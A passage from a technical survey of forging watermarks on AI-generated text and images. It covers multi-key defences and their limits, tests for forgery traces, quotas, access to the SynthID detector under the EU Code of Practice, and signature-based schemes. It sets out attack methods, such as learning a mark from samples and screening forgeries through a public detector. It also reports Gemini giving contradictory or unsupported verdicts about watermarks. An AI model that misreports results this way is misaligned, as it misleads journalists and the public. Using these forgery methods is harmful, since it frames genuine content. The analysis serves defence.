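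The strength of the watermark's bias probably explains part of the difference. Aremu and colleagues used a bias of 4. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, also raised the bias from 2 to 4 for a watermark keyed on three words, so that their forgers would succeed often enough to study. A stronger bias makes the watermark easier to detect in short texts but also easier to learn, so a forgery rate is hard to interpret without knowing the bias.

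What an attacker can learn also depends on what the provider's interface returns. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what each published attack on text watermarks requires. Its most successful forger sends its own prompts to the live model and receives the model's scores for candidate words along with the text. Against the KGW family of watermarks, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries, but only 47% to 64% also passed an automatic quality check. The provider can remove part of that access by returning text without scores. This would not affect the 2024 method by Jovanović and colleagues, which needs only a collection of marked text and no live queries, prompts or scores.

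### Randomized key selection

Using several keys is an obvious remedy if evidence accumulates because the key never changes. Providers could already do this in 2023, but forgers with enough samples could defeat the early proposals. Aremu and colleagues blame how those proposals handled detection, which their own defence changes.

The provider holds a small set of secret keys and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests a text for every key and accepts it only if exactly one shows a significant match. It treats a text that matches no key as unmarked, and rejects one that matches two or more because a genuine response carries only one mark.

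The rule works because a forger can fail by using too many green words. Against a single key, more green words are always better for the forger. A forger who can't tell which key marked which sample learns a blend of all the keys, and text written from it tends to match several keys at once. Using fewer green words avoids the extra matches but risks matching no key.

Aremu and colleagues derive a limit on how well such a forger can do. Assume that each of r keys matches a forged text with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of exactly one match is then:

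r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The left side is largest at p = 1/r, where it equals the right side. The limit is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of keys grows. It does not depend on the number of collected samples. More samples can help the forger tune p, but even the best p only reaches the limit.

The table shows the measured rates for KGW-SelfHash on AdvBench, with harmful text required. It includes a detector that accepts a text if any key matches, to separate the effect of the acceptance rule from that of having several keys.

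| Keys | Theoretical limit | Accept if any key matches | Accept if exactly one matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 68% | 53% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% | 26% |

With four keys, the forgery rate for three other green-list watermarks fell from 77–87% to 15–23%. Choosing at random among four watermarking methods as well as among keys lowered it to 9%. With a larger provider model and eight keys, the rate for KGW-SelfHash was 12%. The drop from 100% to 2% reported in the abstract comes from a smaller experiment on images, so it is not a result for text.

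Using four keys made detection only slightly worse for honest users. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, the provider has to hold each key's rate to about 0.25%. With this stricter threshold, the detector missed 3% of genuine watermarked texts, up from none.

With two keys, the measured rate in the table is 53%, and it was 56% for the Unigram watermark. Both exceed the 50% limit, even though the measured forgeries also had to be harmful. Chance may account for some of this. The proof also assumes that the keys behave independently, and they may not have. If a forger's texts always matched exactly one key, and matched each key equally often, the keys would be symmetric, yet every forgery would pass. Only the assumption of independence rules this case out.

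*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), which presents a later design with the defence as an option, also states explicitly that the limit applies to each attempt separately. A forger with a 37% chance per text who publishes ten independent texts has a 99% chance that at least one will pass. Even for a court or a newspaper judging a single document, 37% is far above the negligible probability that cryptographers require.

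Repeated attempts are also risky for the forger. At the theoretical optimum with many keys, about 26% of forgeries match two or more keys. Among ten independent texts, there is about a 95% chance that at least one matches multiple keys, which would alert the provider and cast doubt on the other nine. The forger can't filter out such texts in advance as long as the detector stays private.

Even so, a multiple match does not prove forgery, because an honest user can produce one by pasting together paragraphs from several genuine responses. Aremu and colleagues recommend that providers send such texts for review without accusing anyone.

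### What would undo the defence

The limit of 1/e applies only to what Aremu and colleagues call a blind forger, one who cannot sort the samples by key. For an attacker who can sort them, the problem reduces to learning a single key.

The test used four keys. In the harshest version, the attacker receives samples labelled with the key used to mark them, trains a classifier on them and uses it to sort 10,000 new samples. The forgery rate was 6% with 100 labelled samples per key and 59% with 500. It levelled off at 65% with 5,000, although by then the classifier identified the right key 92% of the time.

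An attacker would not normally get labels, so the tests also included forgers who group unlabelled samples by their statistics. With 5,000 samples per key, the best of these forgers reached 62% against Unigram and 45% against KGW-SelfHash. Both figures exceed the 42% limit for four keys, so withholding the labels does not by itself make a forger blind.

Forgers who didn't know KGW-SelfHash's configuration had a success rate of at most 1% with the 5,000 samples. It would be unwise to rely on that result, because one of them had reached 35% with the smaller collection of 1,000 per key, and under Kerckhoffs's principle an analyst has to assume that the attacker knows the configuration.

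A deployment review should therefore check whether anything visible correlates with the choice of key. A provider that gives each customer a separate key, or switches keys on a known date, in effect labels the samples by key.

The defence also does not stop a forger who needs only one sample. Researchers have used a single marked image to forge Tree-Ring, a watermark that places a ring pattern in the random noise from which an image is generated. The equivalent for text is the edit described earlier, which turned praise into abuse. The edited text still matches exactly one key, so the detector accepts it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) addresses such edits by embedding in the same text a robust signal that survives them and a fragile one that breaks.

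In the image experiment, forgery sometimes worked better with fewer samples. With four keys, forgeries made from 5 images passed 45% of the time, compared with 2% for those made from 200 or more. A few images may all share one key, whereas a large collection almost certainly mixes keys. The forgeries from 5 images were of visibly poor quality, but a test that started at 1,000 samples would have missed them.

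### Traces that forgers leave

A provider who already uses a single key can still look for signs of forgery afterwards. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues found that forgers who learn from samples leave a pattern in their texts, even in texts that easily pass the ordinary detector. Three of the paper's four authors had also written the 2024 paper on watermark stealing, and the later finding makes that earlier attack look less dangerous.

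Green words cluster in common phrases more in forged text than in genuine text, because the forger knows only what can be learned from the samples. The forger has probably seen a common phrase in the samples and can deliberately pick a green word there, but has to guess when the phrase is rare. The provider has the key and can favour green words equally well in both.

To test for this, the provider records whether each word in the suspect text is green and how often the surrounding phrase appears in a large public collection of text. The provider then computes the correlation between the two across the whole suspect text.

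Genuine text doesn't have a correlation of exactly zero, which complicates matters. Common phrases often leave the model with only one sensible next word, whatever its colour, so genuine text tends to have slightly fewer green words there. Gloaguen and colleagues deal with this by having the provider's model write a fresh text from the first 25 tokens of the suspect one and comparing the two correlations. In simplified form, with S for a correlation and T for the length of each text, the test computes:

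Z = (S_suspect − S_fresh) / √(1/T_suspect + 1/T_fresh)

Suppose the suspect text has a correlation of 0.10 and the fresh text has a correlation of −0.02. If both are 1,000 tokens long, Z is 0.12 / 0.045, or about 2.7. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With 500 tokens each, the same correlations give a Z of 1.9, which is not enough to reject the text at the 1% level.

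Experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues show that length matters. They tried the test on two kinds of forger, one that infers the favoured words statistically and one that fine-tunes a model on marked text. The forged watermarks were keyed on one to three preceding words, and the test was set to wrongly reject 1% of genuine texts.

| Length of the suspect text | Forgeries caught, across the settings |
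|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16% to 62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% to 93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73% to 100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91% to 100% |

In a run with different prompts, the test caught between 3% and 25% of 200-token texts. That is about the length of a long social media post, and one such post may be enough to embarrass a provider. The provider can combine several texts if they come from the same source, so the test is better suited to investigating a campaign than to settling a dispute over one paragraph.

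Collecting more samples does little to hide a forger's traces. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave one forger nine times as much training data, they still detected 87% of its 1,000-token forgeries, down from 94%, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Their statistical forger already had 30,000 samples of 800 tokens each, three times as many as the best-equipped attackers in the experiment by Aremu and colleagues. Genuine text that people had edited did not cause extra false alarms, which matters for anyone who corrects a chatbot's draft before publishing it.

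No proof supports the test. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that a forger who learns the rule adaptively might leave fewer traces. They exclude Unigram because another group showed that forgers can learn its single list perfectly, which leaves no gaps for the test to detect. A forger who stole the key would leave none either. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a text is genuine, but if a long text fails, that is strong evidence that something is wrong.

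### What a quota on generation achieves

A quota effectively limits how many responses one account can request. An account with 100 responses a day needs 100 days to collect the 10,000 samples behind the 79% figure. If the key changes every month, the account can't collect that many samples under one key. Quotas are most useful against attacks that depend on live queries, since the provider has a record of the queries and can cut them off.

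However, attackers can open more accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many quotas would allow. At that rate, 15 accounts could collect 10,000 samples. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

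The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities, and nothing suggests they were targeting a watermark. Anthropic published the account in February 2026, before its commitment to mark the text of new models took effect. The episode is still good evidence that well-funded attackers can pool accounts on a scale far beyond what the published forgeries needed. Anthropic eventually recognized the campaigns, partly from shared payment methods and coordinated timing, so monitoring across accounts catches activity that per-account limits miss. A forger who needs only a few thousand varied responses would be much harder to notice.

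Quotas don't limit how many already public samples an attacker can collect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the text of new models from the day they launch, so whatever users publish unedited becomes a signed sample that anyone can copy. The collector has to work out which texts came from the model, and editing will have removed part of the mark from some of them. But the 2024 stealing method needs only marked text, no matter who requested it.

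The other thing a provider can control is how long it uses a key. Aremu and colleagues point out that a provider with a single key would have to replace it after releasing a certain number of samples, chosen based on the best known attack. If the limit counted everyone's samples, a popular chatbot would reach 10,000 in well under a day, so in practice the provider has to estimate how many samples one attacker could gather.

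The detector must keep checking for the old keys, and each additional key adds a chance of a false match. In the 200-word example, using 100 keys (roughly eight years of monthly changes) would raise the threshold for a 1% false positive rate from about 117 green words to about 127. The increase is modest for texts of that length, but it makes short texts harder to recognize, and the forgery test already works worst on them.

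## Access to the detector and the limits placed on it

A forger who has learned a marking rule from signed samples doesn't know whether a particular forgery will pass. With access to the detector, the forger can check before publishing. The forger can also test content the provider never produced, including failed forgeries, and so learn more than signed samples show, since those are only examples of the provider's marked content.

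A public detector helps even a forger who learns nothing about the key. In theory, the multi-key defence by Aremu and colleagues limits a blind forger to about a 37% chance of success per text. But the forger can check each text with the detector and discard the failures, so finding one that passes takes about 2.7 checks on average (1/0.37). A defence that cut the rate to 2% would raise the average only to 50 checks. The limit still applies to each attempt, but the forger can choose to publish only texts that passed.

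Someone trying to remove a mark benefits in the same way, since a negative result shows that the alterations have gone far enough.

Attackers can also learn about the detection rule itself by choosing each submission based on earlier answers. This usually takes many more queries. For this kind of learning, Cayre and colleagues cite about a thousand queries for one classical scheme and a million for the asymmetric ones. A security analysis has to cover both uses of the detector, because a limit that prevents a million queries can still allow an attack that needs only three.

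### How much an answer reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers are equally likely. If a submission passes with probability p, the average information in the answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A plain yes-or-no verdict gives an attacker one bit of information on average if half of their submissions pass, but only about 0.011 bits if one in a thousand passes. Plain verdicts are therefore least useful to an attacker who is still far from a working forgery, because nearly every answer is "no".

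A detector that returns a confidence score tells an attacker more than one that answers only yes or no. A score with a thousand distinguishable values can carry up to log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, and it varies among failures as well as successes, so the attacker can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Rounding the score to low, medium or high reduces the maximum to about 1.6 bits and still gives an honest user some idea of how strong the evidence is. A score for each word or each region of a picture reveals more than a single total because it also shows where the evidence is.

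A detector can reveal the most when it returns the decoded message. If the payload is 64 bits long, one answer could in principle return all 64. The message also shows which model or customer, for example, the content would implicate. Gowal and colleagues treat detecting the mark and reading its payload as separate problems, and a provider that does so can disclose whether the mark is present while keeping the payload private.

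These numbers are upper limits on the information in an answer, and only part of that information may concern the key. Submitting the same file twice usually reveals nothing new. The numbers are good enough for ranking the kinds of answer, but not for calculating how many queries an attack needs.

Extra verdicts meant to help honest users can also give an attacker information. Gowal and colleagues list when a detector should abstain among the decisions a provider has to make. An "uncertain" result is fairer to the owner of a borderline picture than a forced yes or no, but it also reveals which images are close to the detection threshold. *Reject and Report*, the image watermark with four verdicts, has a "Forged" result that would be as useful to a forger checking whether a forgery had been detected as it would be to a court. Its threat model avoids the problem by assuming that the forger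 can't query the verifier.

### Who gets to run the detector

A provider has roughly five options.

| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Secret detector | Outsiders get no feedback | Nobody else can check content, or check the provider's claims about it |
| Trusted testers | The provider knows who is asking and can cut them off | Few people benefit, the provider picks its own examiners, and one stolen account lets an attacker in |
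| Public service with rate limits | Anyone can check, and the provider can watch and slow the traffic | Attackers get some answers, and users have to upload their files |
| Downloadable software | Files stay on the user's device, and checks don't depend on the provider | The provider can't count queries, limit them or recall old copies |
| Public verification key | Anyone can build a detector and audit its results | It is safe only if the scheme separates checking from marking |

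Keeping the detector secret gives limited protection, since forgers who learned from signed samples beat several watermarks without access to it. Secrecy also defeats much of the mark's purpose, which is to let strangers find out where something came from.

The risk of releasing a detector as downloadable software depends on the scheme. For a green-list watermark, the software would expose the key used to write the mark. SynthID-Image's detection network doesn't include the marking network, but anyone with a copy could still run unlimited checks in private. If a scheme has a public verification key, attackers can already check content themselves, so detector queries give them nothing new, and any proof of unforgeability must assume they have this ability.

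Most of the practical argument is about the public service and how much its rate limits achieve. If each account gets 100 checks a day, an attack that needs a thousand queries takes 10 days on one account, and one that needs a million takes 27 years. With a thousand accounts, the million queries also take 10 days. The forger who needs 2.7 checks per text finishes within minutes on one account. Rate limits therefore don't prevent screening, and they work against attacks that need many queries only if accounts are hard to get in bulk. Quotas on generation have the same weakness.

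Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries per second as one way to protect a detector. They also expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, because social networks, search engines and companies collecting training data will want to check most of what people share online. A platform that checks every upload will send far more queries than a patient attacker, so query volume alone is a poor sign of an attack.

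### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Providers serving the EU are no longer entirely free to choose among these options. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how a company can show that it meets the marking duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market.

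Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, the independent experts who drafted the Code, use "will" for measures that are mandatory for signatories and "encouraged" for those that are optional. Most of the rules on openness for detectors are mandatory, while the advice on rate limits is optional.

Signatories will provide a detector for each marking technique they rely on. They can publish a specification, release software, run a cloud service, or combine these. The detector must be available to the general public if they may encounter the content. For a professional tool with effective safeguards against wider circulation, signatories can limit detector access to the people who see the tool's output.

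Detection must be free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Whatever the provider's size, access is free, with no limit on the number of requests, for certain users, including regulators, the police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and civil society organisations.

As an exception, providers may restrict the watermark detector for free-form text (plain text that can't carry metadata) to verified experts with a legitimate need, a group that includes most of the bodies just listed. Bontcheva and colleagues justify this restriction by the lower reliability of text watermarks and the danger of misleading results, not by the risk of forgery. They want it to end once better detectors become standard.

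Signatories to the Code will follow cybersecurity best practice to protect access to the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. They will also assess how well their marks and detectors withstand malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and whether the detectors can identify tampering meant to misrepresent where content came from. The Code encourages standard precautions here, including rate limits. It doesn't set a number of queries or a maximum success rate for forgers, so two signatories could comply with very different levels of protection.

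Some of the rules conflict. The Code entitles newspapers to unlimited requests, so a stolen newsroom account would be more useful to an attacker than many ordinary accounts. A provider could reasonably verify such users carefully and monitor for unusual patterns, but capping their total requests would violate the Code.

Providers that sign the Code also commit to deleting submitted content immediately after the check, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. This protects a journalist who uploads a confidential photograph, but it makes it harder to notice afterwards that one user submitted hundreds of slightly different versions of the same picture. The provider therefore has to look for such patterns while the checks are running.

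The rules on detection results tend to favor more detail. Signatories will state whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or another method, and will pass on any further information the mark contains. They may also show what proportion of the content is AI-made and which parts. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage giving detailed results only to some users, to avoid confusing the public. This would also reduce what an attacker learns, though they don't give that as a reason.

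By 2 February 2027, signatories to the Code will also make their detectors work together, for example through a standard way of routing queries, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or a shared service. Users would then no longer have to try every company's website. But each new route also gives an attacker another way to query the same detector. If each service counts queries separately, an attacker with access to three routes gets three allowances. The Code requires safeguards against misuse but leaves their design to the signatories.

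### How Google opened its SynthID detector

Google's detector went from waitlist-only access to a public website in less than a year and a half. Google announced the portal on 20 May 2025 (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Two weeks later, only early testers from the waitlist could use it (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*).

| Date | Who could check | How |
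|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Selected journalists, media professionals and researchers | A separate portal |
| November 2025 | Users of the Gemini app | Uploading an image and asking the chatbot |
| May 2026 | Users of Google Search, with Chrome to follow | Asking about an image in the search tools |
| October 2026 | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account | A free public website |

The November step, which Android Authority's *Gemini's getting maybe its most useful upgrade yet* (2025) dates to the 19th, in effect opened the detector to the public for images. The portal stayed closed to most people for almost another year. By 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land, people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times, or roughly 275,000 times a day over the six months. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* reported that Google extended the checks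 to Search that month and announced them for Chrome. Google also offered organisations early access to an interface for automated checks, which it says doesn't retain the images it processes, according to InfoQ (2026).

Kohli (2026) announced the public site on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site recognizes marks on images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome together now exceed a million a day. An attack of a million queries spread over 100 days would add less than 1% to that traffic.

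The site does not accept text, which is consistent with the Code's exception. Requiring users to sign in lets Google count queries per account. OpenAI also runs a checker, which the broadcasters' union EBU lists as covering still images and audio. Users can therefore submit a picture from ChatGPT to two public services, each with its own accounts.

A 2025 analysis of SynthID may assume that the attacker has no access to the detector, but for images that assumption was out of date by November 2025. The October 2025 paper by Gowal and colleagues describes verification as available to trusted testers, so its account of the access conditions is also out of date.

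### Openness, secrecy and who can check the checker

Wider access has already let fact-checkers test images for watermarks without depending on Google to do it. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Snopes found a SynthID mark in a widely shared picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used the same kind of mark to show that a picture of the British home secretary came from OpenAI's tools.

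Openness also lets outsiders test the detector. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a case in which they couldn't do so properly. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of an activist crying during her arrest, although an official had already posted a version in which she was calm. The Intercept asked Gemini to check the crying version for a SynthID mark. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably made or altered the picture, and The Intercept published a story based on it. When asked again a few hours later, Gemini called the picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID. In a third check, it answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

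The White House didn't dispute that someone had altered the picture, so the second answer was wrong. Nobody outside Google could tell which of the other two was right. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the first result, and The Intercept hadn't kept the wording of its question. The Code requires that users be able to download a digitally signed result with a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. With such a record, The Intercept could have proved what the detector returned for a given file, but not that the result was correct.

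The case for keeping a detector secret is that attackers can learn from its answers, and what they learn stays useful for as long as the key does, even if the provider later closes the detector. Opening the detector also makes forgery more worthwhile. A forger can deceive only Google if no one else can read the mark, but once millions of people use the detector, someone who puts the mark on a genuine photograph can get the public to dismiss it as fake.

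For pictures and video, the arguments for openness seem stronger, mainly because only the provider can check its evidence if the detector is secret. They are weaker for short texts, where errors are more common and an accused student may have no way to answer a false result. Even for pictures, a public detector's result shouldn't decide a serious accusation by itself. Zhao and colleagues propose running a tolerant check and a stricter one, which suggests a compromise: the public gets the tolerant check, and the provider keeps the stricter one for disputes. For text, the stricter check could include the test by Gloaguen and colleagues for traces of forgery. If the provider doesn't release the results of that test, forgers can't use it to screen their attempts.

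The Code appears to allow a private second test of the same mark. A second, undisclosed mark might conflict with the Code, because signatories have to offer detection for every marking technique they use to comply.

### Apparently real images flagged as AI

Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

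It would be easy to read this as evidence that someone had forged SynthID marks, but several more ordinary explanations fit the same facts.

The detector may have made a chance error. Gowal and colleagues compare image watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the public detector may well use a stricter setting. If half of a million daily checks involved unmarked files, a rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false flags a day, while a rate of one in a million would produce one every two days. We can't estimate the detector's rate from five flagged images without knowing how many images somebody checked.

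The mark may also have been genuine. A press officer who tidies the background of a real photograph with an AI tool may leave a valid watermark on it, and the politician who posts it may know nothing about the edit. The result "made or edited" would then be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the event never happened. Constantin notes that a result doesn't distinguish making from editing, and that Google's sample result includes a warning that the file may have changed since.

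The software around a detector sometimes reports the wrong result even when the detector works. In July 2026, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) described a fault that staff at the fact-checking site Lead Stories had found in Gemini. They took an AI-generated picture and a real photograph, made a short video of each kind, and checked the files in pairs in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated the first file's result when they asked about the second. It reported a real photograph as marked when it was uploaded after an AI picture, and an AI picture as unmarked when it was uploaded after a real photograph. Google fixed the fault by 16 July. Until then, anyone who checked several files in one chat could have got false positives even if nobody had forged a watermark and the detector had made no error.

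A chatbot can also add its own conclusions. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to respond. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes giving Gemini a wholly AI-generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini answered that the mascot had been added to a real photograph, a distinction that a watermark verdict wouldn't have supported.

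Google's update doesn't show which explanation applies to the five images. A provider may respond to such a report by adjusting a threshold, rewording a result or repairing the detector. Only some of those changes would mean the original verdict was wrong.

The best evidence would be the original camera file, checked in a fresh session alongside the copy that the politician posted. If the original is clean and the posted copy carries a mark, either an editing tool or a forger added the mark in between. If the original is flagged too, a detector error or AI processing in the camera becomes more likely.

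A provider could narrow this down further if it kept fingerprints of its output, which are compact descriptions that still match after small changes. A valid mark on a picture with no matching fingerprint would be grounds to suspect forgery. The Code allows providers to keep fingerprints, under strict privacy conditions, but does not require it. Without fingerprints, even the company that owns the key may be unable to tell a forged mark from one its own tools added during a forgotten edit.

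## Schemes with a proof that forgery is infeasible

Forgers can learn a green list from samples because the provider applies the same rule to every text. They can't learn to produce digital signatures this way, so several schemes embed one in the watermark. An attacker who requests any number of marked texts and runs the detector freely still has no feasible way to produce a forgery. In some schemes, this holds even if the attacker has the verification key.

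These schemes have a proof that anyone who could forge the watermark could use the same method to forge the underlying signature or break another named component. The guarantee therefore holds only as long as those components are secure, and only for what the definition counts as a forgery.

### Signing one block of text and hiding the signature in the next

A signature can't go into the text it covers, because writing it in would change the text and invalidate it. The simplest construction avoids this by dividing the output into blocks of equal length:

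1. The model writes the first block as usual.
2. The provider signs that block with the private key.
3. The provider encodes the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the signature stays readable even if some bits are wrong.
4. The model writes the second block, and the encoded bits steer its random choices.

To check a text, the detector decodes the signature from the second block and uses the public key to verify it against the first. In a longer text, each block after the first carries the signature of the block before it.

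The code has to be pseudorandom, meaning that its output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key. A language model already chooses its words at random, so readers without the key can't tell when the code's output replaces the model's own random bits.

The proofs treat text as a string of bits. Suppose the model would make the next bit a 1 with probability 90%. If the encoded bit is 1, the scheme always writes 1. If the encoded bit is 0, it writes 1 only 80% of the time. The two cases are equally common, so the overall probability of writing 1 is still 90%. In general, if the model would write 1 with probability p, the written bit matches the encoded bit with probability 1 − |p − ½|, which is 60% here. This probability falls from 100% when the model has no preference to 50% when only one bit is possible. Predictable text therefore introduces errors, which the code has to correct along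 with any later edits.

Only the signature prevents forgery. In the version that Song and Shahabi analyse in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, the signing key is the only secret, and even the keys for encoding and decoding are public. The code lets the signature survive small changes to the second block, and because the code looks random, it also protects the quality of the text.

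An ideal pseudorandom code, the strongest kind, rejects anything far from a genuine codeword, even if the attacker can query the encoder and decoder. Lin and colleagues explain why this guarantee doesn't carry over to ordinary text. The decoder has to tolerate the errors that predictable passages introduce. An unpredictable passage has no such errors, so a forger can use the whole allowance for edits, and the detector will accept a text further from the original than it should. Adding a signature prevents this because it covers the text itself, however many errors the embedding introduced.

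In the simplest construction, the signature no longer matches if an editor changes even one bit of the first block, although the error-correcting code can tolerate many changes to the second block.

### Deciding which texts belong to the provider

An analyst can't judge whether a detector is right without knowing which texts it should accept. Song and Shahabi start from a ledger, a log of every prompt and response. An ideal attribution mechanism applies a fixed selection rule to the ledger and returns yes or no for any text. Running one in practice would be a bad idea because stored conversations can leak, some business customers choose a service that retains nothing, and a public ledger would need constant updating.

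A watermark should give the same answers as the ideal mechanism using only a short key. Song and Shahabi call a watermark faithful if no feasible attacker with generation and detector access can find a text on which the two disagree. A text that the watermark accepts but the ideal mechanism rejects is a false positive, and it is a forgery if someone caused the error on purpose. The opposite disagreement is a failure of robustness.

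The ledger corresponds to the list Q in the forgery game, but the selection rule adds something the game lacks. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, or a libel. The text is then in the ledger, and in the ordinary game it doesn't count as a forgery because the signer really did produce it. Song and Shahabi exclude such text by measuring how predictable each block was:

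B = |½ − p₁| + |½ − p₂| + … + |½ − pₙ|

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gave to the bit it wrote at position j. When the model copies, every probability is close to 1, so each of the n bits adds about ½ and B is about n/2. The scheme signs a block only if B is below a chosen limit, which must be less than n/4. After any other block, it hides random bits in place of a signature. A copied libel therefore doesn't get a valid signature. If the model agrees to write the libel in its own words, the scheme can still sign it, since the text is then the provider's own.

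The limit also excludes a lot of ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 65,000 entries, each token takes about 16 bits to write in binary. If the model's output has one bit of entropy per token, B is at least 0.47n, so the provider would hardly ever sign anything. A practical version would need a much more compact binary encoding of tokens.

Checking text before a block is complete causes a subtler problem. Someone who watches a response appear bit by bit can guess the last bit of an unfinished block and, if the text is random, be right half the time. The guessed text isn't in the ledger at the first check but may be added a moment later, so a detector with a fixed key can't match the ledger at both times. Song and Shahabi therefore allow checks only when a block is complete.

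### Signatures that tolerate edits

In December 2025, Song and Shahabi conjectured that signatures could be made to survive small edits. Two months later, they and Huijia Lin had a construction with a proof.

Lin and colleagues build a robust signature by replacing the ordinary hash with a property-preserving one, which lets anyone compare two short hashes to tell whether the full texts are close. The provider hashes a block, signs the hash with an ordinary signature scheme, and embeds both the hash and the signature in the next block. The detector checks the signature on the hash, then uses the hash to decide whether the block it is examining is close enough to the one the provider signed.

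The security proof considers a forged block that passes verification. The hash and signature that came with it are either new or copied from a genuine text. If they are new, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature. If they are copied, the attacker has found two distant texts that the hash wrongly classifies as close. A secure hash of this type makes such pairs infeasible to find, even for an attacker who knows the hash function and chooses both texts.

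The hash can also help undo edits. Given the hash of the original block and an edited copy, the detector can find exactly which bits differ and flip them back, without the language model or the prompt. Lin and colleagues call this recoverability and prove that a forger can't make the detector "recover" a passage that the provider never wrote.

Recoverability reduces privacy. If a user changes a client's name in a chatbot's draft before publishing it, anyone who holds the verification key may be able to recover the original name.

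### What the edit-tolerant definition guarantees

The edit-tolerant definition changes one condition in the forgery game. The forger no longer wins just by producing something that isn't in Q. A scheme is unforgeable if, for every feasible attacker:

Pr[ Verify(vk, x\*) = true and no passage of length ℓ in x\* is close to a text in Q ] ≤ negl(λ)

Two strings are "close" if they satisfy a closeness predicate, a fixed yes-or-no rule for comparing them. Lin and colleagues use Hamming distance for their concrete schemes, so two strings of equal length are close if they differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions. The length ℓ determines how much of the text has to be close. The attacker can query the detector in the secret-key version of the definition and has the verification key in the public-key version.

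The main theorem combines two ingredients. One is a method of hiding messages in blocks of n bits so that they survive a given amount of editing. The other is a robust signature that tolerates the same edits and is short enough to hide in one block. The resulting watermark has two guarantees, each with a negligible chance of failure:

- The detector accepts any text that contains two consecutive blocks close to two consecutive blocks of a genuine response.
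- If the detector accepts a text, at least one block in it is close to a genuine block.

The guaranteed length is 2n for detection and n for unforgeability because each signature covers only the block before it, which leaves the block carrying the last signature unprotected. A detector can require a longer chain of r blocks, and all but the last must then be close to consecutive blocks of a single response. With five blocks, the unprotected share falls from a half to a fifth, but the detector misses any excerpt shorter than five blocks.

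The guarantee also protects honest people who thoroughly rewrite a chatbot's answer, whom the usual guarantee against false positives doesn't cover.

The definition allows any text around the genuine passage. This is useful to a teacher, because the check still detects a page copied from a chatbot inside a long essay. But a libellous article can also pass the check by quoting two blocks of harmless chatbot text. Such an article isn't a forgery under the definition, so a provider should never report that a whole document carries its mark when the evidence covers only one passage.

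Lin and colleagues derive two concrete schemes from the theorem. Both need a secure signature scheme and a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

| | Secret-key scheme | Public-key scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tolerated | A constant fraction of the bits | A fraction that shrinks as blocks get longer, and none at the start of a block |
| Further assumption | An ideal pseudorandom code, known to exist if a problem called learning parity with noise is hard enough | Hash functions that behave like perfectly random functions |
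| Text required | Very unpredictable throughout | Some unpredictability in every short chunk |

With two-block checking, the secret-key scheme remains unforgeable even if the provider publishes the verification key. However, Song and Shahabi note that existing pseudorandom codes provably lose their robustness against someone who holds the decoding key, so publishing the verification key would help people who want to remove the mark.

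The unpredictability condition for the secret-key scheme looks like a mistake. It requires each block of n bits to have a min-entropy (a measure of unpredictability based on the likeliest outcome) of at least 4√(½ − ε) · n bits, where ε is less than ¼. That comes to more than 2n bits, but a string of n bits can have at most n, so no language model satisfies the condition as printed in the February 2026 version. The general theorem doesn't depend on this condition, and Song and Shahabi's limit on B suggests that a workable one exists, but the corollary can't support claims about a real model until someone corrects it.

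### How one word can reverse the meaning

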